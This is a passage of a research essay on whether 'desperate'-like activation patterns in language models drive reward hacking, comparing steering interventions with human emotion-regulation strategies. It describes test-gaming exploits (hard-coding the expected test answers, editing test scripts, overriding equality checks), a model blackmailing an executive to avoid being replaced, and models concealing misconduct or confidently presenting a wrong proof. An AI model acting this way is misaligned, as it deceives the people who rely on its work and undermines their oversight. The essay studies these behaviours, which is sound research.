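# Where to intervene on affect-like model states that precede reward hacking

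## Reward hacking, steering and the stages of emotion regulation

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on a test or reward signal without doing what the task's designers wanted. Much of the evidence comes from language models that write software, because automated tests grade their work and a program can pass a test without solving the intended problem. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) identifies patterns in the internal computation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". The "desperate" pattern may be a warning sign of reward hacking. On a programming task that the model could not solve honestly, this pattern rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating.

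If that pattern helps to produce the cheating, a developer could change the task, what the model attends to while it works, how it interprets a failed test, or the reaction itself once it has started. People have much the same options with their own emotions, and psychologists have spent decades comparing them. Their findings yield predictions about which point of intervention should work best and what side effects to expect. It is unclear whether those predictions hold for a language model, which has no face or heartbeat and may feel nothing. Anthropic took no position on whether the model has feelings, and *affect-like state* here means only a pattern of this emotion-related activity that affects behavior.

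### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function `is_prime(x)` that returns true when x is a prime number. One of the tests contains a mistake: it requires `is_prime(7)` to be false. Seven is prime, so no correct function can pass. The model can still get a perfect score:

```python
def is_prime(x):
    if x == 7:
        return False
    return x > 1 and all(x % d for d in range(2, x))
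```

The code above passes every test, but the function is still broken. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests for this kind of hacking. It alters the tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions, and tells models to put the instructions first. Any pass is then a hack, so there is no need to infer the model's motives. The models used four methods. Some special-cased the tests, as in the code above, and some edited them. Others redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true, or wrote functions that counted their own calls in order to return different answers to the same input.

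Most tasks can be solved, and the only reason to game them is that gaming is easier. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave each agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) a folder with a problem statement, a solution file to fill in, some test cases and a script that runs them. The agent could game the task by writing the expected answers into its program, submitting a program that looks them up in the test file, or rewriting the script. They also held back some test cases without telling the agent, so a solution that worked only on the visible ones could fail on the rest.

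Reward hacking arises because the score is only a proxy for the intended goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of passing tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Training strengthens whatever scores well on the proxy. The word "reward" is a little loose when applied to evaluations, because a model being evaluated usually receives none. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, defends the usage in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), treating cheating on its evaluations as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training.

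An exploit also counts as reward hacking whether or not the model misunderstood the task. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, whether one of its exploits fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its exploits to be what the user wanted.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between releases, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the next. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

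### Activations, directions and steering

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of processing steps called layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an *activation*.

An activation with only two numbers can be drawn as a point on graph paper. The activation h = (2, 1) lies two steps to the right and one step up. A *direction* is an arrow on the same sheet. The arrow v = (0.6, 0.8) points up and to the right and is one unit long, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The *projection* of h along v is how far h reaches in the arrow's direction, ignoring any distance to the side. It is the sum of the products of the matching numbers: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A second activation, (5, 5), has a projection of 7. The arithmetic is the same for activations with thousands of numbers.

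An *emotion vector* is a direction of this kind that Anthropic derived from the model's activations on stories about characters experiencing the emotion. A high projection along the "desperate" vector at a token means, roughly, that the model's activation there resembles its activations on stories about desperate characters.

*Steering* changes a model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do it. In the formulas, p is the projection of h along v, and τ is a threshold the experimenter picks.

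- Addition replaces h with h + s·v. The number s sets the strength, and a negative s pushes against the arrow. With s = −1.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1.1, −0.2) and its projection drops from 2 to 0.5. The activation (5, 5) becomes (4.1, 3.8) and drops from 7 to 5.5. Both lose the same amount, although only one was high to begin with.
- Capping replaces h with h − max(0, p − τ)·v. With τ = 4, nothing happens to (2, 1), whose projection is already below the cap. The activation (5, 5) is 3 over, so the cap subtracts 3·v = (1.8, 2.4). That leaves (3.2, 2.6), with a projection of exactly 4.
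- Flooring replaces h with h + max(0, τ − p)·v. With τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) is 1 short and becomes (2.6, 1.8), with a projection of 3. The activation (5, 5) stays as it is.

The choice between addition and capping matters if "desperate" activation comes in bursts. A cap would then edit only the moments after a string of failures, whereas addition changes every token it is applied to. Meek and colleagues had some reason to expect bursts, because they saw projections fluctuate just before a hack along a direction that separates reasoning about hacking from reasoning that declines to hack.

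The term "capping" can mislead. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced "activation capping" for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. The goal was to stop the projection onto this direction from falling, so the main formula sets a minimum, or a floor in the terms above. A footnote gives the version with a maximum.

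Their method for choosing the threshold also applies to other directions. They collected projections from 912,000 responses, tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and found that the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving ability. They also had to intervene at several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in one open model and 16 of the 80 in another. The best settings reduced harmful answers to prompts designed to get around the models' safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

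Moving a projection does not guarantee a change in behavior, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) steered a model along the same axis after its persona had drifted during long coding sessions. Larger doses brought the projection steadily back toward its usual range, but a judge's scores of the visible answers did not recover. The experiment covered only one layer and a few doses, but its result is reason enough to treat a normal-looking projection alone as weak evidence that a model will behave normally.

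### The process model of emotion regulation

The psychologist James Gross sorted the many things people do about their emotions by treating an emotion as a process with an input and an output (*Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, 1998). A person evaluates a cue, and the evaluation triggers tendencies to act, feel and react physically, which the person may modify before they show. Regulation can therefore work on the input, before the reaction is fully active, or on the output, once it is under way. Later accounts divide the process into four parts: the situation, attention to it, the appraisal of what it means, and the response. *Cut! that's a wrap* explains that each of Gross's five families of strategies targets one of these parts, with two families targeting the situation.

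*Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002) illustrates the families with the example of a student the night before an exam. An exam too long for anyone to finish in time would more closely resemble the coding tasks above.

*Situation selection* means choosing which situations to enter. For example, the student signs up for a course that has an essay instead of an exam. *Situation modification* means changing a situation the student is already in. For example, the student still has to take the exam but persuades the teacher to cut two questions, or to give credit for a note listing the questions they didn't have time to answer.

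*Attentional deployment* changes what the student attends to without changing the exam. For example, the student might focus on the question on the desk instead of the clock on the wall. *Cognitive change* alters what the situation means to the student. The student still sees that time is short, but concludes that the exam is too long for everybody, so blank answers won't prove stupidity. The best-known form is *reappraisal*, in which a person interprets the situation differently and feels a different emotion as a result.

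*Response modulation* starts once the student is panicking. The student might breathe slowly or keep a straight face. Gross also includes drugs that slow a racing heart. Keeping a straight face is *suppression*, which for Gross means holding back the outward expression of an emotion already under way. This is much narrower than self-control, since a student can look calm while copying from a neighbor, and not every student who looks terrified cheats.

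The word "stage" suggests a stricter timetable than the evidence supports. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies*, recorded the brain activity of sixteen people as they looked at unpleasant pictures. With intense pictures, suppression reduced a brain response in the same early period as distraction did, though by less. The researchers attribute this to participants receiving their instructions before each picture appeared, which let them prepare. Strategies are therefore better grouped into families by the part of the process they target, regardless of when the person plans them. A cap on a model's activations should be classified the same way, because a developer installs it before the task begins but it does nothing until the projection exceeds the cap.

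Gross also conceded that his simple diagram left out feedback, in which an emotional response changes the situation and sets off a new round, as often happens. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of an employee whose apology softens an angry boss. A response can also make the situation worse, as when a student panics for five minutes and then has five minutes less to finish the exam. When a coding agent's attempt fails, the error messages are added to the text from which it produces its next attempt.

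### From the student to the coding agent

*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) already draws on Gross's model in its design for language-model agents with lasting personalities, and it keeps an agent's internal state separate from its outward behavior. Gross's five families are easy to match to points in a coding agent's work, but the match is an analogy that needs testing, and it could fail in at least two ways.

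A person's emotion lasts for a while, which gives regulation something to work on. But Anthropic found that emotion vectors are mostly "local": they track the emotion relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than steadily tracking its mood. Steering also has no obvious human counterpart. A cap on "desperate" is in the table's response row because it acts on a reaction that has already begun, but it might work by changing how the model interprets failure.

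The analogy makes testable predictions. Giving the model an honest way out of an impossible task should reduce both the "desperate" activity and the hacking. Telling it to sound calm should change its wording but have little effect on the activity, and probably little on the hacking.

The table's examples are illustrations, and some are untested. Zhong and colleagues did try the ones for situation modification.

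| Family | Stage | Point in the coding agent's work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation selection | Situation | Which task the agent gets | Screen out tasks whose tests contradict the instructions |
| Situation modification | Situation | How the task is built | Hide the tests or make them read-only; let the agent stop and call for a human |
| Attentional deployment | Attention | What the agent attends to while the task stays the same | Point it back to the written specification and away from the count of failed tests |
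| Cognitive change | Appraisal | How the agent reads failure | Tell it that a failed test may mean the test is wrong |
| Response modulation | Response | What its activations and outputs may do | Cap the "desperate" projection; ask for calm wording; hold back code that a monitor flags |

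## Whether desperation-like states cause reward hacking

The argument for intervening on "desperate" activity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The state is real, and researchers can measure it.
2. It rises before the model hacks.
3. Changing it changes how often the model hacks.
4. It is therefore a sensible target for anyone who wants less hacking.

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives good evidence that the activity of a desperation-like state is measurable and that steering it changes the hacking rate. The evidence that this activity precedes hacking is thinner, because it comes from individual transcripts. If steering the state upward produces more hacking, then the state can cause hacking, but there is only weak evidence that it normally does, which a developer who plans to suppress the state needs to know.

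### What the "desperate" vector measures

Anthropic's emotion vectors cover 171 words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". The researchers derived the vectors from stories that Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote.

To test whether a vector made this way responds only to emotional vocabulary, the researchers varied a single number in otherwise identical prompts. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors must have been responding to what it implied. The "desperate" vector also became active during ordinary work, for example well into one coding session, when the model detected how fast it was using up its token budget.

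The emotion vectors also predict the model's choices. Anthropic offered the model pairs drawn from 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, such as helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to pick the activity that activated positive emotion vectors more strongly. Steering with a positive emotion vector while the model read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

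The patterns also appear in another company's model. *Gemotions* (2026), a project published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated the extraction on Google's open model Gemma4-31B, using 171,000 stories that never named the emotion they depicted. Vectors for near-synonyms pointed in almost the same direction. For example, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.974, where 1 means identical directions. Automatic clustering without human labels grouped "calm", "peaceful" and "serene" together.

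It is less clear what the vectors measure. Stories about desperate characters usually also describe a predicament, such as a deadline or a last chance, and a vector taken from many such stories could represent the predicament as easily as the emotion. In the blackmail test described below, the "desperate" vector also first became active while the model was reading other people's desperate emails, so a high reading does not by itself establish whose desperation it reflects.

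### The rise before the hack

In Anthropic's main example, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model eventually noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. For example, if every list were evenly spaced, like 3, 5, 7, 9, a program could average the first and last numbers and multiply by the length of the list to get the correct sum, 24, without reading the middle numbers. For the list 3, 5, 7, 100, the same program would return 206 instead of 115. The model submitted a shortcut of this kind, which passed the tests but didn't work as a general solution.

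"Desperate" activity climbed from a low start to its spike at the thought of cheating, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes two more transcripts. In one, the task was to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but made a genuine attempt. "Desperate" activity rose steadily and stayed high while the model claimed to give up, carried on and wrote "I'm stuck" several times. The activity fell when the model settled on proving a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the activity spiked again when the model briefly doubted that the trivial case would be enough. Toward the end, activity on the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose, and the model confidently presented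 a final proof that was wrong.

In the other transcript, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. "Frustrated" activity peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. "Desperate" activity rose gradually over 847 attempts, while the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing the output into filenames or sending it out through DNS queries. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Near the end, "sorry" activity rose as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

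Both transcripts fit the idea that "desperate" activity builds up through failure, but they are much weaker evidence that it leads to hacking. Each is a single case that Anthropic selected, shows only correlation, and does not end in a clear hack. On the inequality, the model ended up dodging the problem and making a mistake. With the broken tool, it ended by apologizing, even though it had failed hundreds of times and could have made up an answer.

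Anthropic is suitably cautious, reporting that these vectors rose before hacking in "some cases" and that some undesirable behaviors "may be downstream of representations of negative affect". The published curves average activity over 500 tokens for the inequality and 2,000 for the broken tool. This can show a slow build-up, but it makes it hard to tell whether a spike came just before or just after a decision.

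To know whether a rise predicts hacking, researchers would need to count failing runs with high activity that ended honestly and hacks that came without any rise. The same system card describes episodes, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which negative emotion vectors rise and hacking is not the usual result. The model intends to write one word, writes another, notices the mistake and repeats it. Across 40 examples, the "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" vectors spiked at the first error and stayed high until the model recovered, while "calm" and "content" did the reverse. The model usually recovered and finished its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

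Anthropic's later system cards add evidence linking task failure to distress, but not distress to hacking. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic graded the emotional tone of about 40,000 conversations from its chat service. It labeled 3.8% negative, and task failure accounted for 94.1% of those. In its coding product, about 2.4% of sessions were negative, again almost all because of task failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern. These grades measure only the tone of the text, so they could miss a state that doesn't show in it.

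### What steering does to hacking and blackmail

The steering experiments are better evidence, because the researchers changed the state themselves and observed the effect on hacking. Steering with the "desperate" vector made Sonnet 4.5 hack more often on coding tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet, while steering with the "calm" vector made it hack less often. The text of Anthropic's post gives the direction of these effects but no rates.

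The two vectors had opposite effects, which suggests that disrupted reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase in hacking. Any strong push on a model's activations can disrupt its reasoning, which might make it cheat more. If that were the only cause, a push toward calm should have increased hacking too.

When the researchers steered the model by subtracting "calm", it hacked with visible agitation, including capitalized outbursts and the line "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding "desperate" increased hacking by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so the outbursts can't be what produces the hacking.

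The numbers for blackmail are firmer. In this test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. "Desperate" activity spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail him. Across a set of similar scenarios, an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time, though the released version rarely does. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the snapshot's rate to 72%, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%.

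These figures show that emotion vectors can have large effects on behavior, but they don't measure the size of the effect on reward hacking. The blackmail scenario has no test to game, and it involves another person's secret and a threat to the model's own future.

Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. A developer who reduced every unpleasant emotion might therefore make harmful behavior more likely. Increasing pleasant emotions isn't reliably safe either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common in Mythos Preview.

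### Attempts to repeat the result

Independent projects have found it easier to reproduce the vectors than the effect of steering with them. *Gemotions* reran the blackmail scenario on Gemma4-31B, 100 times per condition. The results leaned in the expected direction, but chance could plausibly explain the differences at that sample size. The unsteered model also blackmailed 86% of the time, which left little room for an increase. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and met most of its own criteria for finding the vectors, but steering had the opposite of the expected effect.

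Two projects, both using very small models, came closer to measuring hacking itself. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) compared a model's activations after a pressuring message with those after a calm one, steered the model along the difference, and measured its probability of choosing a shortcut over an honest answer on four prompts. Steering worked as expected in a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but backfired in one with 0.8 billion. Four prompts are too few to tell whether size explains the difference.

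*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, which also has about 2 billion parameters. The prompt described seven failed attempts and included a threat of shutdown if the eighth failed. The model could cheat in the first version by changing a setting that marks the solution as verified, and in the second by copying a stored answer. The source is weak because the forum LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against machine-written text, and the two AI judges that labeled the cheating agreed only moderately. Steering with "calm" alone did little in the first version. In the second, steering toward calm and steering away from it both reduced cheating. Steering toward "calm" and "confident" together raised cheating from 26% to 44% in the first version and lowered it from 46% to 8% in the second.

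| Source | Model | Behavior | Steered away from calm or toward distress | No steering | Steered toward calm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldenberg and Gross, on Anthropic's study | Claude Sonnet 4.5, early snapshot | Blackmail | 72% | 22% | 0% |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma4-31B | Blackmail | 89–91% | 86% | 82% |
| Usman | Qwen 3.5 2B | Choosing a shortcut | 59% | 52% | 45% |
| Usman | Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Choosing a shortcut | 12% | 16% | 27% |
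| *Emotion steering moves cheat* | Gemma-2-2B | Faking verification | 28% | 26% | 22% |
| *Emotion steering moves cheat* | Gemma-2-2B | Copying a stored answer | 24% | 46% | 13% |

None of these projects measured reward hacking in a large model, so Anthropic's result is still the only such result. I would trust it for Sonnet 4.5 but be wary of assuming it holds for other models.

### From "can cause" to "normally causes"

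If inducing a desperation-like state makes a model reward hack more often, it doesn't follow that such a state caused the reward hacking that occurred without the intervention. Similarly, if reducing the state stops the reward hacking, this doesn't prove that the state had caused it. An injection of adrenaline might make students more likely to copy from a neighbor, but some of those who copied without it may have calmly planned to do so.

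Steering with "desperate" or "calm" applies a constant push, and a strong push can move activations outside the range they would reach on their own. The fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% therefore shows that a large enough push can prevent the behavior, but not that the ordinary rise in "desperate" activity caused the original 22%.

Two explanations fit what Anthropic observed. Failure may raise the "desperate" state, which then leads to the hack. Or failure may raise the state and separately make the hack more likely, so the state is a side effect. Researchers could tell these apart by letting a model fail as usual while preventing the state from rising above its normal level, for example with a cap. If hacking fell, some of failure's effect on hacking would come through the state.

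Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, provide figures that make this concrete. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with four tests that matched the written specification and one that contradicted it. Three of the five models in their main experiment cheated. Those three did so in 68% of runs without added pressure, and in 86% of runs in a condition with repeated failure and criticism. Call x the cheating rate that would remain if the failures continued but a cap held the "desperate" state at its no-pressure level. The share of the increase that passes through the state would be:

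(86 − x) / (86 − 68)

If x were still 86, the share would be 0, and the state would have no causal role. If x fell to 77, the share would be one half, and if it fell to 68, the share would be 1.

Even if the share were 1, the cheating rate would still be 68%. Intervention might lower it further, since agents in the no-pressure condition also faced a test they couldn't honestly pass, which may have raised the state in them too. Still, most of the cheating in this experiment seems to have occurred without much provocation.

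The increase from 68% to 86% also calls for some caution. Ozer and Nti had registered a plan to pool repeated failure with a threat of shutdown, but the pooled effect was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They found the effect of repeated failure only when they later analyzed the two separately. The shutdown threat had no effect, with cheating at 67%. This is some evidence against the desperation account, since a threat of shutdown should be at least as alarming as a failed test. The threat may never have raised the state in these models, but Ozer and Nti could not check this because they measured behavior rather than activations.

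The other two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't cheat once in 240 runs. If failure raised "desperate" activity in them as it did in Sonnet 4.5, that activity wasn't enough to produce hacking.

Experiments that apply emotional pressure through prompts are also hard to interpret because the prompts convey other things too. Usman sent the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model eight kinds of follow-up message after it had attempted an impossible task. A message called "pressure" produced talk of shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 3 for urgency, 2 for threat and none for shame. But the "pressure" message said that only the visible tests mattered and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, which is closer to permission than to stress. Usman also detected shortcuts by searching for phrases such as "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", so in some of the 11 runs the model may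 just have repeated the message. By a stricter measure, which counts runs that passed all the visible tests but failed some hidden ones, there were 3 shortcuts in 20 runs.

Usman also measured how far each message shifted the model's activations from their values under the calm message. "Urgency" shifted them the most and "pressure" the least, so the size of the shift predicted the behavior poorly.

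*AI emotions and aligned behavior*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports a similar difficulty with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model cheated on 83 of 100 attempts at impossible coding problems when told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The rate rose to 97% with a threat to feed it distressing text if it cheated, and to 99% with a promise of pleasant text if it didn't. The threat and the promise had almost the same effect, so emotion probably didn't cause the increase. The post's explanation is that any mention of cheating introduces the idea.

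### Whether the vector only registers failure

Peiris develops the "side effect" explanation into a full alternative. On this view, the model represents how tight its constraints are, whether anyone is monitoring it, and which options remain. Human writers describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector taken from emotional stories will partly line up with the model's representations of them. The "desperate" vector would then roughly measure having no way forward, and this situation, rather than the emotion, would drive the hack.

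The unprovable inequality fits this reading. "Desperate" activity fell when the model found a way to produce something, and "satisfied" activity rose even though the proof was wrong. The only improvement was that the model now had a way to finish the task. Peiris says the steered model that cheated in a composed tone also fits, because a model driven by desperation should sound desperate.

I find the point about tone less convincing. People can be desperate without showing it, and an internal state can influence a decision without influencing the wording around it. The inequality isn't decisive either. A person who has talked themselves into a bad proof may well feel relieved, because emotions follow what people believe about their situation, even when they are wrong.

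Peiris proposes a test that uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into many more specific features. Researchers could apply one to the task-failure transcripts and see when the features associated with reward hacking activate. If they activate before "desperate" rises, or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation is a correlate of the situation and not a cause of the hack. The test would be informative, but timing alone can't settle the question, because a feature for "the tests are gameable" might activate first while desperation still determines whether the model acts on it.

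Peiris also suggests running the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its misconduct, which Anthropic analyzed with other tools. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss some of the most worrying behavior. This test seems worth running whichever account of reward hacking is right.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because in the process model an emotion depends on an appraisal of the situation, and "There is no honest way to pass, and I have to pass" is an appraisal. If a representation like that drives the hacking, changing the situation or how the model interprets it should work better than dampening the "desperate" activity that follows. Steering might still help, but only where the vector's activity correlates with the situation.

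### Learned reward-seeking

A model might also hack without any distress, because training taught it to pursue whatever the grader rewards. To measure this tendency, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders value finishing the task by any means. If the copies behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does.

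The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was also much more sensitive to the grader after extra training had taught it to hack. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the extra training.

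The two copies of o3 faced the same task and differed only in their beliefs about what the grader and the leaders wanted. That difference changed promise-breaking by 78 points. Desperation alone does not easily explain this result.

Reward-seeking also explains the high rate of cheating without added pressure. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of all its runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which they tested afterward, cheated in all 120, whatever the pressure. In 97% of the cheating runs, the agent's reasoning recognized the conflict between test and specification, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. This looks more like working toward a score than losing control. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, so the strength of reward-seeking in released models may be quite different.

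Reward-seeking and desperation could both contribute to reward hacking. Training may teach a model that passing the tests matters most, which makes a shortcut attractive from the start. A desperation-like state may then affect whether and when the model takes it, for example on the sixth attempt instead of never. This would fit the summing task, where the model tried an honest solution first. It would also mean that the benefit of reducing "desperate" activity depends on the model. Reducing it would not help if a model exploits the tests on its first attempt, because the state has no time to build up.

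### If the vectors are concepts and not emotions

Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection, about what kind of thing the vectors are. James Gross developed the process model, so the objection bears directly on whether his work on human emotion applies here. The two argue that emotions, at a minimum, interpret a situation and reorganize the rest of the mind in response. When a person is frightened, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. These changes last for a while and then fade.

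Goldenberg and Gross credit Sonnet 4.5 with some interpretation, since its vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. But they see the vectors' consistency as a reason for doubt, because human emotions have no such fixed signature. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies by Lindquist and colleagues found that categories like fear and anger did not consistently activate distinct brain regions. A vector that looks the same every time seems to Goldenberg and Gross more like the *concept* of fear than an instance of it.

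One argument that emotion vectors don't reorganize the model's processing is that its computation has a fixed structure at every step. On this view, the vectors influence the output in the same way as any other feature of the context, without narrowing attention or permanently changing how the model weighs new information.

This last claim can be tested. Although a language model's structure is fixed, the model uses its activations to calculate how much weight to give each earlier part of the text, so a change in activations at one layer can alter what information later layers use. Researchers could check whether high "desperate" activity shifts weight from the specification to the failing tests. A state could also last beyond a single step because the model rereads its own "I'm stuck" each time it continues. Goldenberg and Gross accept that a system without a body could in principle have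 emotions, and they ask for evidence of changes like these.

Much of the case for intervening holds even if the "desperate" vector encodes only the idea of an emotion, not the emotion itself. Steering with it increased hacking in Sonnet 4.5 in either case. The vector could also still be used to detect problems. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect this way during training, to find and fix poorly framed tasks. A task with contradictory tests is worth fixing whatever the model's internal state.

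Some predictions borrowed from human psychology assume that an emotion builds up across a whole system, such as the prediction that a reaction is easier to prevent early than to suppress once it has started. These predictions would lose support if a concept vector only activates when the concept is relevant to the text. Nothing would then build up, and a late intervention could work as well as an early one.

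## What suppression and reappraisal do in people

The idea that an emotion is easier to prevent than to hold back comes mostly from experiments that compare reappraisal with suppression. Typically, volunteers watch something unpleasant while following an instruction about how to handle their feelings, and researchers compare them with volunteers who only watch. Reappraisal usually works better, but its advantage is modest and depends on what is measured. Researchers have rarely measured honesty, the outcome closest to reward hacking.

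### What the instructions ask for

Gross showed 120 students a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. He asked the 40 in the reappraisal group to adopt a detached attitude and think about the technical side of the procedure, so that they wouldn't feel anything. He asked the 40 in the suppression group to behave so that someone watching them wouldn't know they were feeling anything. The rest just watched the film. The groups didn't differ in how much they looked away or covered their eyes, so neither strategy was simply a way of avoiding the film.

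The suppression instruction covers only outward expression, so someone who follows it may still feel just as upset. Reappraisal also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. In his 2002 review, Gross defines it as "construing a potentially emotion-eliciting situation in nonemotional terms".

Other researchers use "suppression" to mean trying not to feel an emotion or trying not to think about something. A student running out of time in an exam could keep a straight face, try not to feel panicked, or try not to think about the clock. These efforts have different targets and different results.

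Trying not to think about something has a poor reputation, largely because of a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. The textbook chapter *Chapter 14* describes how they told some participants not to think about a white bear and later to think about one, while others did the two tasks in the opposite order. Those who suppressed the thought first later had it more often than those who had been free to think about it from the start.

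A study's label doesn't reliably show which instruction its participants received. In *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) found that some studies of "suppression" had told people to reappraise, while others had told them to suppress thoughts or facial expressions. They therefore classified each study by its instructions instead of its label. Experiments on models need the same care, because "stay calm", "don't sound upset" and "don't think about cheating" are three different interventions.

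### How well the strategies work on average

The standard comparison is *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012), a meta-analysis that pooled 306 experimental comparisons of strategies from the process model, all taken from earlier studies. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in instructed emotion regulation success* (Brady, Kneebone and colleagues, 2018), the comparisons came from 190 studies, most of them with participants aged 18 to 30.

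Webb and colleagues expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average scores of people using a strategy and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. A positive d means the strategy moved the emotion in the intended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person using the strategy does better than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the strategy had no effect.

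| Family | Strategy | Average effect (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentional deployment | Whole family | 0.00 |
| | Distraction | 0.27 |
| | Concentrating on the emotion or its cause | −0.26 |
| Cognitive change | Whole family | 0.36 |
| | Reappraising the situation | 0.36 |
| | Reappraising one's emotional reaction | 0.23 |
| | Taking another perspective | 0.45 |
| Response modulation | Whole family | 0.16 |
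| | Suppressing expression | 0.32 |
| | Suppressing the feeling | −0.04 |
| | Suppressing thoughts of the event | −0.12 |

The family averages hide differences between strategies within each family. Attentional deployment averages near zero because distraction helps about as much as concentration hurts. Cognitive change works more than twice as well as response modulation on average, but these averages are misleading about reappraisal and suppression, the two strategies that psychologists compare most often. Suppressing expression has an effect of 0.32, close to the 0.36 for reappraising the situation and larger than the effect of reappraising one's own reaction.

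These figures also combine different kinds of outcome. *Chapter 14* gives the results from Webb and colleagues separately for what people reported feeling, what their bodies did and how they behaved:

| Family | Reported feelings | Physiology | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentional deployment | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Cognitive change | 0.45 | No reliable effect | 0.55 |
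| Response modulation | No reliable effect | −0.19 | 0.90 |

"Behavior" here means signs of emotion, such as a look of disgust, not good or bad conduct. Response modulation has a very large effect on these signs, no reliable effect on feelings, and a small effect on physiology, opposite to the intended direction.

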